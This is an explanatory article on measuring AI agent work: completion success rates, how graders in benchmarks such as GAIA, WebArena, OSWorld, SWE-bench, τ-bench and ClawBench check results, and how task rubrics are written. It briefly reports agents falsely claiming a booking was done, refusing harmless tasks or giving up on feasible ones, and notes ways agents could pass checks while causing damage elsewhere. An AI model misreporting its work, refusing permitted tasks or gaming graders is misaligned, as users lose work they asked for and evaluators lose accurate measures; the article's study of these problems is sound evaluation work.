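# Completion success rate and task-specific rubrics as measures of multi-step AI agent work

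## What is being measured when an agent is given a whole task?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as searching a database, editing a file or running a program, and use the results to decide what to do next. After the agent has worked on a user's assignment, whether for ten steps or two hundred, someone has to decide whether the assignment is done. Evaluators mainly use two measures for this. The completion success rate is the share of attempts that count as finished. A task-specific rubric is a list of criteria for judging one kind of work, which evaluators write when they have no general check that separates good results from bad ones.

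Older benchmarks for language models (fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule) were simpler to mark. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions, and the score is the share of right answers. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with benchmarks for agents, where success means finishing a task from end to end. The evaluator has to compare whatever the agent produced, such as a program or a changed record, with an outcome that would count as right.

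The steps also depend on each other. An agent that opens the wrong customer's record at step 3 will edit the wrong record at step 4 and email the wrong person at step 5, whereas a wrong answer to one exam question doesn't affect the next. If each of twenty steps independently goes right 95% of the time and mistakes can't be corrected, all twenty go right only about 36% of the time. That figure is too low for real agents, which see error messages and can go back, but the way errors compound still makes accuracy on single steps a poor guide to whether the job gets done.

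### The terms, in one example

An example from *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, can illustrate most of the vocabulary. A customer asks an agent to book a flight. Suppose the agent searches, picks a flight, enters the passenger's details and tells the customer that the booking is complete, but the airline's database contains no reservation.

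A *task* is one assignment with a defined starting state and defined criteria for success. Here it consists of the request, the database as it stood beforehand, and the requirement that a matching reservation exist afterwards. One run at a task is an *attempt*, which many papers call a "trial". Models do not produce the same output every time, so evaluators usually have the agent make several attempts at each task. The *transcript* (or "trajectory") is the full record of an attempt, with every message, tool call and result. The *outcome* is what exists when the attempt ends, which in this case is a database without a reservation. A *grader* is the code, model or person that decides whether the attempt met a requirement.

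A grader that looks only at the closing message would pass this attempt, and one that queries the database would fail it. The practitioners' guide hamel.dev's *How do I evaluate agentic workflows?* has a similar case: for an agent that cancels orders, the test should confirm that the order's status changed before the agent told the customer so. The guide's general advice is to treat the agent as a black box at first, decide whether it met the user's goal, and go through the individual steps only afterwards, to find out why attempts fail. That is the main use of the transcript. (The choice of automatic check, whether a database query, a test suite or a comparison of text, is a subject of its own.)

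A model by itself only produces text. The *harness*, which some papers call the scaffold, is the software that passes the model instructions, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. The *agent*, as the term is used here, is the model and the harness together. Engineers also use "evaluation harness" for the program that sets up the tasks and collects the scores, but "harness" alone here always means the agent's harness.

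### The completion success rate

Suppose there are $N$ tasks and the agent makes $R_i$ attempts at task $i$. Let $s_{i,r}$ be 1 if attempt $r$ at task $i$ is a full success and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{1}{R_i}\sum_{r=1}^{R_i} s_{i,r}\right).$$

The inner sum gives each task its own rate, and the outer sum averages those rates, so that every task has equal weight. Here is the calculation for three tasks with four attempts each:

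| Task | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Task's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book a flight | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Move a return date | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Obtain a refund | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

The success rate is (1.00 + 0.75 + 0.00) / 3, or about 58%. Because every task has four attempts, dividing the seven successes by the twelve attempts gives the same answer. The two methods can give different answers when attempts are missing. If a server fault lost two of the refund attempts, pooling would give seven out of ten, or 70%, even though the agent is no better than before, while averaging within tasks first would still give 58%. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute, averages within tasks first by default, according to UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations*.

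The choice of which attempts go into the denominator matters at least as much. If the agent gave up on all four refund attempts without producing anything, an evaluator who excluded them as "no answer" would have two tasks left and a success rate of 87.5%. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, wrong and missing answers both count as zero by default, and both stay in the denominator. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), a comparison of coding agents, sensibly counts attempts that run out of time or steps, most of which fail, and excludes those lost to a fault in the testing equipment.

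The completion success rate measures whether the agent accomplished the task, not whether the run ended normally. A run can end normally and leave the task undone, as the booking agent's did. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure normal endings separately with a "valid completion rate", the share of attempts that terminate normally and submit something a grader can evaluate, whether or not it is correct. In a study of 52,168 transcripts, they found that some runs that ended normally left the task unsolved, and some that ended abnormally had still earned credit.

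The overall success rate also doesn't show how successes are spread across tasks. An agent that attempted each of the three tasks four times and succeeded two, two and three times would have the same 58% success rate as the agent in the table, but it would have solved every task at least once and no task on all four attempts. Evaluators distinguish these cases with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k do.

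### Where the measure came from

Usability testers evaluate ordinary software by measuring how often people complete tasks with it. NIST's *Common Industry Specification for Usability* (2007), a draft standard from the US standards institute, defines the completion rate as the percentage of participants who "completely and correctly achieve each goal", and groups it with measures that ignore how people reached the goal. In spoken-dialogue research, success depended on the system itself providing what the user needed. Danieli and Gerbino's *Metrics for evaluating dialogue strategies in a spoken language system* reports 1993 trials of a telephone service for Italian train times. The trials measured "transaction success", meaning whether callers got the information they required. Among first-time users, a cautious version that confirmed each item separately succeeded in 77.6% of calls and a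 freer version in 51.0%, though the cautious one needed nearly twice as many turns. *PARADISE* (1997), by Walker, Litman and colleagues, defined each task as a key of required values, such as departure city and departure time, so that two different conversations with the same result would get the same mark for success.

Benchmarks from 2023 and 2024 applied the idea to language-model agents: SWE-bench (repairing reported faults in software projects), WebArena (tasks on websites), GAIA (questions for a general assistant) and τ-bench (customer service with a simulated customer). In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) count more than 200 agent benchmarks that have appeared since 2024. Of the 54 benchmarks they ran, 13 were largely saturated, with the best models scoring above 90%.

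### What a rubric adds

Walker and colleagues conceded that their key could not show that some solutions are better than others. An express train and a local train to Milan both match it. This is a small flaw when evaluating a timetable service, but the method fails for an agent whose task is to write a market analysis, because there is no key. Thousands of different reports would be acceptable, many more would not, and checking the state of a database would not distinguish them.

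Teachers had this problem with essays. *Understanding Rubrics* (1996), an article published by ASCD, an American educators' association, defines a rubric as a scoring tool that lists the criteria for a piece of work and describes levels of quality for each, from excellent to poor. The work that led to rubrics began with *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), in which Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 readers grade 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-point scale, with no common criteria. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received seven or more. The median correlation between readers was 0.31. The study was designed to reveal disagreement, and its readers included lawyers and business executives as well as English teachers, so these figures are probably near the worst case. By 1974 Diederich had a rating slip with eight criteria that gave double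 weight to ideas and organization, and a 1977 monograph used the word "rubric" for a scoring guide (Suskie, 2015, *An assessment beach read*).

A rubric for an agent's work is usually less fine-grained than a teacher's, with criteria that a grader marks only as met or not met. Anthropic suggests three for a conversation about a refund: the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly, and based its answer on the policy it had looked up. The same task also includes a check that the refund went through, so a rubric and an outcome check can be used together. Rubric results can also be turned into a success rate, once a scoring rule sets which criteria an attempt must meet to pass.

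When no single end state is correct, the rubric has to define success, so it needs to be specific to the task. A market scan, due diligence for an acquisition and a scientific report are all research, but each needs a different standard for "comprehensive". A rubric for the market scan might require the report to name the largest sellers, give a source for every revenue figure and keep different years apart, all of which a grader can check. A criterion such as "the report is thorough" would leave graders to apply their own standards, as the 53 readers did in 1961. Even a specific rubric reflects somebody's opinion of what counts, and Anthropic advises frequent calibration against human experts when an AI model does the grading.

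### The score belongs to the model and the harness together

An agent's success rate measures the model and its harness together. Zhang and colleagues write the agent as $H_h[M_m]$, harness $h$ applied to model $m$. The harness determines what the model sees of each result, how the model's text becomes an action, what stays in view once the conversation grows long, and when to retry or stop. If the harness cuts a database's error message out of the model's view and a booking fails as a result, the failure lowers the success rate even though the model may not be at fault.

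Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. That gap is larger than the gains of 2 to 4 points that papers present as meaningful advances in a model. Liu and Han object that most such comparisons run each pairing of model and harness only once, although scores from ten runs of one unchanged agent can differ by as much as 6 points. They ran seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a vetted subset of SWE-bench, and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed the pass-or-fail result on a median of 13% of tasks, and so did running the same agent twice. No harness led consistently, and Claude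 Opus 5.5 scored between 93.1% and 95.1% on a set of easier tasks whichever harness it ran in.

Some pairings differed by more than that. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, the harness OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses, apparently because it did not continue responses that had hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it scored 14 points higher than one of them. Shi and colleagues ran eight models in two harnesses each and found that the spread between models was about five times as wide as the spread between harnesses. Even so, when two models are similarly strong, a harness effect of several points can determine which scores higher.

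Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how well a ranking would hold up under comparable conditions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For rankings of complete agents on new tasks of the same sort, the estimates were between 0.935 and 0.994. For rankings of the underlying models, where the harness could also vary, they were between 0.148 and 0.841, depending on the benchmark. Even infinitely many tasks would raise the estimates for models by at most about 0.10, because the remaining uncertainty comes from having tried too few harnesses. A buyer can therefore rely on a leaderboard to choose between two finished products, but the same leaderboard might mislead someone who wants to know which of the underlying models is stronger.

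## How does a benchmark check that a task was completed?

An agent's success rate is the share of its attempts that a grader marks as passes. Benchmark designers build the grader before any agent runs, so they must decide in advance what evidence will count. Some graders compare the agent's answer with a stored one. Others inspect the files, settings or records that the agent leaves behind, or run the software it has repaired. All of these graders make mistakes. A *false pass* is a pass for work that did not complete the task, and a *false fail* is a fail for work that did. A stricter check usually produces fewer false passes but more false fails.

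### Matching an answer

The simplest check is to compare the agent's answer with a stored one, which works for questions with a short answer. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) has 466 questions that are conceptually simple but tedious for a person, each with a single correct answer. One of the hardest concerns a NASA astronomy picture from January 2006 of two astronauts, one of whom appears much smaller than the other. The agent has to identify the smaller astronaut and his NASA group, then find the member of that group who had spent the least time in space as of August 2023, excluding those who never flew. It must give that member's last name and his time in space in minutes. The stored answer is "White; 5876".

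GAIA instructs the agent to finish with the words "FINAL ANSWER" and then a number, a few words or a list, without units or abbreviations unless the question asks for them. The grader normalizes what follows those words, using different rules for numbers, strings and lists, and compares it with the stored answer. GPT-4's answer of "$89706.00" for a fast-food chain's food sales therefore passed, although the stored answer has no dollar sign. The astronaut question specifies commas as thousands separators, but its stored answer has no comma, so a character-by-character comparison would fail an agent that followed the instruction.

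A correct answer of this kind is good evidence that the agent got through the intermediate steps. A guess on a four-option exam question is right a quarter of the time, but a guess is very unlikely to produce an answer like 5876 minutes. Mialon and colleagues compare their questions to proof-of-work puzzles in cryptography, which are hard to solve but easy to check. But GAIA grades only the final answer and not the transcript, because several routes can lead to the same answer and its designers saw no simple way to grade them. Models without web access answered some of the web-browsing questions correctly from memory, and an agent that found the stored answers online would also pass.

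False fails mostly come from the questions. The grader rejects a second answer even if it is defensible, so Mialon and colleagues had two more people answer every question independently. Only 68% of the questions needed no changes, and the designers repaired or dropped the rest. Web pages also change, so a question about the butterfat in a pint of ice cream asks for the US standard as Wikipedia reported it in 2020. People usually ask assistants vaguer questions, for which a useful reply might include sources or explain how the assistant interpreted the question. Answer matching cannot give credit for that.

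In 2023, people answered 92% of the GAIA questions correctly, and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%. The best agent in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used Claude Opus 4 and scored 64.8% on the 165 public questions. Several generations of models have been released since that result.

Some designers use looser comparisons. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, built working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a shop's management system, and wrote 812 tasks for them. For the tasks that ask for information, WebArena has three ways of comparing answers:

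- **Exact match.** The name of the customer with the most cancellations must be "Samantha Jones" and nothing else.
- **Required text.** Asked for the customer with a certain phone number, the agent must include "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com", in any wording.
- **Equivalent meaning.** For the walking and driving times between two places, GPT-4 judges whether the answer means the same as the stored one, since "2h58min" and "2:58" are both fine but swapping the two times is not.

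A benchmark can check whether an answer contains the required text instead of requiring an exact match. This avoids failing a correct answer for its phrasing, but an agent that pasted the entire customer list would also pass if the list contained that text.

### Inspecting what the agent left behind

The flight booking that never reached the database showed that an agent's closing message is poor evidence that it changed anything. For tasks that require a change, WebArena's graders check the site itself. One such task is to post a question on the forum about "whether I need a car in NYC". The agent opens the forum, chooses a section, writes the post and submits it. The grader then finds the latest post's address, loads the page and extracts the text. The attempt passes if the address contains "/f/nyc", the New York section, and the text contains "a car in NYC".

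This establishes that a post exists and is in the right place. The keywords are a rougher test of the content. A post that reads "Should I rent a car in New York City?" would fail, although it asks what the user wanted to know, and one that reads "Never bring a car in NYC" would pass. For a task that asks the agent to open a list of code changes awaiting review, the grader requires one exact web address, so an agent that reached the same list through an address with an extra sorting option would fail.

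Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, extended this kind of check from websites to whole computers. OSWorld 1.0 has 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, using ordinary programs such as a browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. One task requires the agent to delete the cookies that Amazon has stored in the browser. It proceeds as follows:

1. The benchmark software starts a virtual machine from a saved snapshot and sets up the files and windows that the task requires.
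2. The agent works with mouse and keyboard commands until it signals that it has finished, declares the task impossible or runs out of steps.
3. The software does any tidying up that the check needs, such as saving an open file or restarting a program.
4. A *getter* function extracts the relevant evidence from the machine, in this case the browser's cookies.
5. An *evaluator* function tests that evidence, in this case for whether Amazon's cookies are gone, and returns the score.

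For an office document, the getter fetches the finished file, and the evaluator compares it with a reference file or checks particular properties, such as the page style. For a change of settings, the check may read the program's configuration file. The 369 tasks needed 134 different evaluation functions, and writing and testing each task's check took about two hours. Some evaluators can give partial credit.

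Written as a formula, the method shows why it accepts different routes to the same result. Suppose an attempt consists of the actions $a_1, \ldots, a_T$ and leaves the machine in the state $s_T$. With getter $g$ and evaluator $e$,

$$\text{score} = e\big(g(s_T)\big).$$

The formula does not include the agent's actions, so any two attempts that end in the same state get the same score. Earlier datasets such as Mind2Web instead scored agents by comparing their actions with a recorded sequence. If a task consists of five independent edits to a document, an agent can make them in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders and produce the same document each time. A comparison with one recorded order would reject the other 119.

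An agent can pass some OSWorld tasks by writing code instead of clicking through the graphical interface, so a high score is weaker evidence of skill with that interface than one might expect from a benchmark of "computer use". One task is to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value from the cell above. A person would click and drag, while an agent can write a short Python program to edit the file, and either method passes. Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed the benchmark and found that a terminal alone was enough for about 15% of the tasks, and that scripts could replace much of the clicking in another 30%.

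The evaluator receives only $g(s_T)$, the extracted evidence, so it can miss damage elsewhere on the machine. If the getter extracts only cookies and the evaluator checks only that Amazon's are gone, an agent that deleted every cookie in the browser, or the user's documents as well, would still pass. Designers can add checks for damage, but only for damage they have thought of. False fails occur when an evaluator requires something the instruction left open. Epoch AI describes a task that asks for rental cars "from the 10th to the 11th" but whose evaluator also requires a time of noon on both days.

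Both benchmarks include tasks that nobody can complete. In one WebArena task, the agent has to find a shop's phone number that the site doesn't list, and the correct answer is "N/A" or an equivalent. OSWorld has 30 such tasks, most of them requests for features that a program lacks, and the agent gets credit for declaring failure. These tasks are meant to penalize agents that make things up, but a correct refusal is weak evidence of understanding, since an agent that declared every OSWorld task impossible would score 8%. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 recognized 78% of the impossible WebArena tasks when instructed to stop at them, but it also gave up on 55% of the feasible ones. Without that instruction, it recognized only 44%, yet its overall success rate rose from 11.7% to 14.4%.

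The best agent scored 12.24% on OSWorld in 2024, and scores were close to 70% when Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark. Some of that gain may not be due to better agents, because OSWorld's maintainers rewrote most of the instructions and checks in July 2025 and have kept changing them. About a tenth of the tasks depend on live websites, so they can become harder or impossible when a site changes. WebArena avoids that problem by hosting its own copies of websites. OSWorld's successor, OSWorld 2.0, divides longer tasks into checkpoints.

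### Running the repaired software

A benchmark can check programming work by running the code. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 issues, mostly bug reports and feature requests, from 12 Python projects on GitHub. A programmer had already resolved each issue and changed the project's tests along with the code. The researchers ran those tests before and after applying the programmer's fix. Tests that failed before and passed afterwards, called *fail-to-pass* tests, detect the reported problem. Tests that passed both times, called *pass-to-pass* tests, cover behavior that a fix should leave intact. The researchers discarded candidate issues that had no fail-to-pass tests.

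The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It does not get the new tests. It submits a patch, which is a file listing the lines to add and remove. The grader restores the original code, installs the project, adds the tests, applies the patch and runs them. If $F$ is the set of fail-to-pass tests and $P$ the set of pass-to-pass tests, then

$$\text{resolved} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every test in } F \cup P \text{ passes,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

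A test that is missing from the results counts as failed. If the patch doesn't apply, the grader tries to repair its formatting, and gives a zero if the patch still doesn't apply. A patch that fixes the bug but breaks something else gets no partial credit.

One of the tasks comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. A section headed "Other Parameters" was formatted incorrectly when a certain setting was on. The model that Jimenez and colleagues examined edited the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on. One test failed because the documentation generated with the setting off didn't match the expected text. A check that covered only the case described in the issue, with the setting on, would probably have passed the patch.

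The agent's patch need not resemble the programmer's. The original fixes change 33 lines on average, but an agent may solve the problem in three lines or in a different file. Jimenez and colleagues removed tasks whose tests use functions or classes that the programmer's fix introduced, since the issue seldom mentions their names and an agent could not guess them. Other unstated requirements are harder to filter out. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes an issue about a fault with negative hours, but the tests also require negative minutes to work, so an agent that fixed only the reported fault would fail.

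A faulty patch can pass because the tests cover only some of the program's behavior. The grader runs the tests in the files that the programmer edited, a small part of a large project's test suite, so a patch can break something elsewhere undetected. The tests also don't measure readability or efficiency, and Jimenez and colleagues warned that the models' code was often worse than human code in those respects.

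Claude 2, the best of the first models tested on SWE-bench, resolved 1.96% of its GitHub issues. Three people vetted each candidate task for SWE-bench Verified, which kept 500 tasks. According to Anthropic, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40% to over 80% within a year.

### Simulated conversations

A customer service agent has to find out what the customer wants before acting, so a fixed instruction is not enough to test it. In *τ-bench* (2024), a language model plays the customer and the agent under test plays an employee of a shop or an airline. The agent cannot see the customer's instructions, but it has the company's policy and tools for looking up and changing records.

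Suppose the customer wants to return two of the three items in an order and to know how much money will come back. The agent asks for details, finds the order, checks the policy, registers the return and states the amount. When the conversation is over, the grader compares the final database with the one that a correct handling of the request would have produced. It also searches the agent's messages for information that the customer needed, which here is the amount of the refund. The two results multiply:

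$$r = r_{\text{database}} \times r_{\text{information}},$$

where each factor is 0 or 1. An agent that registers the return correctly but never states the amount scores zero, and so does one that quotes the right amount and forgets the return.

Comparing the entire database catches errors that OSWorld's selective getters can miss. If the agent returned the third item as well, the records would differ from the expected ones and the attempt would fail, even though no one wrote a check for that mistake. But the task must have exactly one correct final database, so the simulated customer needs precise preferences, down to which card should receive the refund. If the agent offered store credit and the customer accepted, the attempt would fail. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a task in the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, because it found a loophole in an airline's policy that gave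 the customer a better result than the expected one.

The agent's actions and statements before the end of the task count only if they altered the database or the required information. An agent that skipped an identity check would get the same mark as one that carried it out, and a false promise made in passing would not lower the mark. The simulated customer can also make mistakes. If it leaves out the second item, even a careful agent will end up with the wrong database.

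τ²-bench made the customer more active. In τ-bench only the agent can use tools on the database. τ²-bench added a telecom setting in which the customer has tools too, as *MUA-RL* (2025), a paper on training agents for such conversations, explains. This resembles technical support. If a phone has no connection because it is in airplane mode, the agent can't change that setting and has to talk the customer through it. The final state then depends on what both of them did. A pass is evidence that the agent diagnosed the fault and gave instructions that the simulated customer could follow, while a fail could be the fault of either.

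### Live websites

All of these benchmarks run in an environment that the evaluator controls and can reset, except for the parts of GAIA and OSWorld that use the open web. An evaluator can't control or reset a real shop's website, where a successful test would mean a real order. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by stopping the agent at the last moment. Its 153 everyday tasks, such as making purchases, booking appointments and applying for jobs, take place on 144 live websites.

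For each task, a person first completes the procedure in a recorded browser and identifies the final request to the website, such as the one that would place the order or send the application. The agent then attempts the same task on the real site, where its searches, page loads and form entries go through normally. When the browser is about to send a request that matches the final one, the benchmark software copies the request's contents and blocks it. In trials with the human runs, the software blocked the final request on all 153 tasks and never blocked ordinary browsing.

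A *model judge*, an AI model that grades the attempt, decides whether the agent completed the task. It receives the task, the human recording, the agent's recording (video, screenshots, network traffic, messages and browser actions) and the contents of the blocked request. The agent may take a different route from the person, but the request must contain the same or equivalent values. An attempt fails if a key field is wrong or missing, or if the agent stops before submitting.

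Because the request never arrives, the judge can't know whether the website would have accepted it. An application with a badly formatted date might pass even though the server would have rejected it. The block also covers only the request that the annotator identified, so an agent that found another way to submit might place a real order. For this reason, Zhang, Wang and colleagues left out tasks that involve several irreversible steps, a real payment with no safe place to stop, or a code sent to someone's phone.

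Human reviewers also graded two of the models on all 153 tasks. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is also the judge model, the judge and the reviewer gave the same verdict on 93.5% of tasks. For GPT-5.4, they agreed on 85.0%. The judge passed 10 of GPT-5.4's attempts and the reviewer passed 13, but they disagreed about 23 attempts, so they had no passes in common. A judge that failed every attempt would have agreed with the reviewer 91.5% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge passed 51 attempts and the reviewer passed 53. The same calculation gives 47 shared passes, so the judge's verdicts on that model are much more credible.

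Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest success rate of the eight models, 33.3%, and GPT-5.4 had 6.5%. These are lower than the scores of comparable agents on WebArena and OSWorld, and newer models have since come out. Part of the gap comes from failures that have little to do with planning or understanding. Many websites blocked the agents as bots, which usually counts as a failure, and some agents refused harmless tasks or stopped just before the final step. Someone who wants an agent to run errands would want the score to include those failures, but they make it harder to compare how well models reason.

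### Success rules in current benchmarks

Newer benchmarks mostly reuse these checks, but they differ in what they count as a full success. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a study of whether agents can work for a requested length of time, ran tasks from 18 benchmarks and listed each one's scoring rule. Eleven define what counts as a pass. The other seven report only a continuous score, so they have no completion success rate unless someone chooses a threshold.

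Percentages from different benchmarks may therefore measure different things. In AgentTime's runs, GPT-6 Astra passed every test in 77.8% of its attempts at 12 tasks from DeepSWE, a programming benchmark. On 14 tasks from ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild a program without seeing its source code, it passed an average of 74.0% of the tests. An agent could reach that average without fully rebuilding any program. The table covers twelve of the eighteen benchmarks, plus ClawBench.

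| Benchmark | What the grader checks | What counts as full success |
|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Answer to a question | Exact match with the reference answer |
| CORE-Bench v1.1 | Set of answers, many of them numbers | Every answer correct, with numbers inside a set interval |
| AppWorld | Final state | Every test of the state passes |
| TUA-Bench | Final state, with partial credit | Score of 1 |
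| OSWorld 2.0 | Weighted checkpoints | Every checkpoint met |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | The task's tests | The tests pass |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Hidden tests and tests of existing behavior | All pass |
| ProgramBench | Hidden tests of the rebuilt program | All pass (95% counts as "near-resolved") |
| Agents' Last Exam | Task-specific check, with partial credit | Score of 1 |
| ClawBench | Blocked request and recording, against a human run | Model judge gives a pass |
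| PaperBench | Weighted rubric of pass-or-fail items | No rule |
| PPTArena | Model judge's scores for following instructions and for appearance | No rule |
| YC-Bench | Money left in a simulated company | No rule |

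## How is a rubric written for a particular workflow?

A task needs a rubric when an automatic check can't grade it, often because many different results are acceptable. *FinEvo-Bench* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent ten files about a fast-growing materials company and asks whether the company's finances support a credit line of 120 million yuan. The reference answer recommends 60 million for one year, with collateral and staged payments. An agent can still get credit for recommending another amount, as long as it supports the figure with numbers, deals with the main risks and doesn't present its advice as the final lending decision.

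Requests also leave out requirements that anyone in the trade would take for granted. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a walking tour for elderly visitors, which needs rest breaks and accessible routes, though the person asking may not mention them. In a professional example from *FinProBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), brokers' research reports always disclose the risks of an investment, although requests for such reports never mention risk disclosure.

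Some qualities are hard for a program to measure. In one task from *OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026), an agent compares two ways of clamping a part for machining and submits a workbook with calculation code. A program can confirm that the code runs and agrees with the workbook, but someone has to judge whether the clamping is mechanically plausible.

Much office work needs no rubric. In one task from *AGIBenchmark* (2026), the agent must match six supplier invoices line by line with purchase orders and delivery records, post the ones that match and report every discrepancy. The grader compares the posted invoices and reported discrepancies with the correct ones. Because there is only one right answer, a rubric would just add errors made by whoever applied it.

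### A supplier that billed twice

An invented case can show how to write a rubric. A packaging supplier called Marlow billed a company twice for one delivery in March, on invoices 4471 and 5108, and the company paid both. A manager tells the agent: "I think Marlow billed us twice in March. Find the duplicate, get the money credited to us and let them know. Leave a note on the case."

The agent can read the invoices, delivery records, payments and the company's written procedure. The procedure has five stages: confirm the duplicate against the delivery records, calculate the refund from what the company actually paid, obtain the finance manager's approval, post the credit to the supplier's account, and notify the supplier. In the test, a simple program plays the finance manager and approves any request that states an amount.

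The records contain two traps. Each invoice is for 120 cartons at \$18.50, or \$2,220.00, but the company took a 2% discount for paying the duplicate early, so Marlow owes the company 2,220.00 × 0.98 = \$2,175.60. An April invoice, number 5240, is for the same amount, but it belongs to a genuine second delivery, and the company paid it in full.

If someone asked the manager what good work would look like, the answer might be: find the right invoice, get the sum right, follow the rules, post it properly, tell the supplier and don't break anything. Two graders could easily read those wishes differently. Ten binary criteria leave much less to interpretation:

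| | The wish | The criterion | Where the grader looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the right invoice | The note names invoice 5108 as a duplicate of 4471. | Case note |
| 2 | Find the right invoice | The note states that one delivery record covers both invoices. | Case note |
| 3 | Get the sum right | The note gives the refund as \$2,175.60, to within one cent. | Case note |
| 4 | Follow the rules | The finance manager approved the amount given in the note. | Approval log |
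| 5 | Follow the rules | The approval has an earlier timestamp than the first credit posted. | Approval log, ledger |
| 6 | Post it properly | Exactly one new credit stands on Marlow's account at the end. | Ledger |
| 7 | Post it properly | The credit is for the amount given in the note. | Ledger, case note |
| 8 | Tell the supplier | A message to Marlow's billing contact names 5108 as the invoice billed in error. | Sent messages |
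| 9 | Tell the supplier | The message states the amount of the credit. | Sent messages |
| 10 | Don't break anything | Every other invoice, payment and supplier account is unchanged. | Ledger |

A program can check the approval, the postings and the amounts. A person or a model judge has to read the explanation in the note and the message to Marlow. Anthropic recommends using code wherever it works and models where the grading needs flexibility.

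### From the procedure to the criteria

The writer of a rubric usually starts from the procedure that professionals already follow and decides what each stage should produce. To write a rubric for analyzing a company's financial statements, Deng and colleagues had an expert combine an institution's description of the work, a procedure tested in practice and a set of real cases. Each stage of the procedure became a group of criteria, such as profitability (15 points) and cash flow (13 points), and the full rubric has 32 criteria worth 100 points in total. It has no points for valuing the company, because the procedure includes a valuation only when the client asks for one.

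When nobody has written the procedure down, a rubric can be based on finished work. Wang and colleagues collected at least 20 documents for each of 57 financial occupations, all written by people doing that job, from at least three institutions per occupation. A model listed the features of each document, and the researchers kept those that appeared in at least 60% of the documents. This method can identify requirements that professionals follow but don't state. But frequency is a rough guide to value. A 60% threshold would include boilerplate that every firm copies and exclude an excellent analysis that only the best analysts perform.

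*SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from "skills", files of written instructions that a harness can give an agent for a particular kind of work. A reference agent attempted each of 842 tasks once with the skill and once without it. Another agent compared the two transcripts and the files they produced, and drafted criteria from the differences. *Completion criteria* cover the final files, and *process criteria* cover what the agent did to produce them, such as intermediate checks. Two experts then split compound criteria, removed superficial ones about formatting and gave each a clear condition for passing. The comparison focuses the rubric on what the skill adds, but it can miss a necessary step that the reference agent takes without being told, because that step appears in both transcripts. With only one attempt on each side, some of the differences will also be due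 to chance.

Process criteria shouldn't be stricter than the job requires. Anthropic warns against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers didn't anticipate. The invoice rubric therefore lets the agent open either the payments or the delivery records first. But it requires approval before posting (criterion 5), because a manager who sees the request after the money has moved can no longer prevent a mistake.

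Next, the rubric writer splits the criteria until each tests one thing. *Xpertbench* (2026), a set of 1,346 professional tasks from ByteDance's Seed team, requires each criterion to cover one requirement that a grader can mark true or false. "Post it properly" became criteria 6 and 7 because an agent can post the right amount twice, or post once with the wrong amount. One criterion in *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 200 long web-browsing tasks, could be split further. It requires a recipe page to show Parmesan, balsamic vinegar, a title, an oven temperature and a cooking time. If the page lacks only the cooking time, the grader must either fail a good recipe or overlook the omission.

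Splitting criteria can also go too far. Wang and colleagues chose not to reduce every criterion to a single fact, because complex financial tasks would then need more than 1,000 criteria. They also allow graded items, such as one that gives up to four points based on how many named risk measures a report lists. It is sensible to stop splitting a criterion when its parts can no longer fail separately in a way that matters to the user.

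Each criterion also has to refer to something the grader can observe. A grader can't check "the agent understood the problem" against the files, but can check whether a case note names invoice 5108. Every requirement in *Odysseys* comes with a description of how to verify it, and the last column of the invoice table serves the same purpose. In *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), a model reads an agent's failures and proposes new criteria, each of which must be one sentence about an observable action, phrased positively. For example, a criterion requires the agent to open a document within three searches instead of forbidding more than three searches in a row without opening one.

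The same instructions flag existing criteria that nearly every run satisfies, because they can't separate good runs from bad ones. That is sound advice for comparing agents, but it could damage a rubric that has to decide whether a job is done. For example, nearly every agent will send its message to the right supplier, but a run that sends it to the wrong one has still failed.

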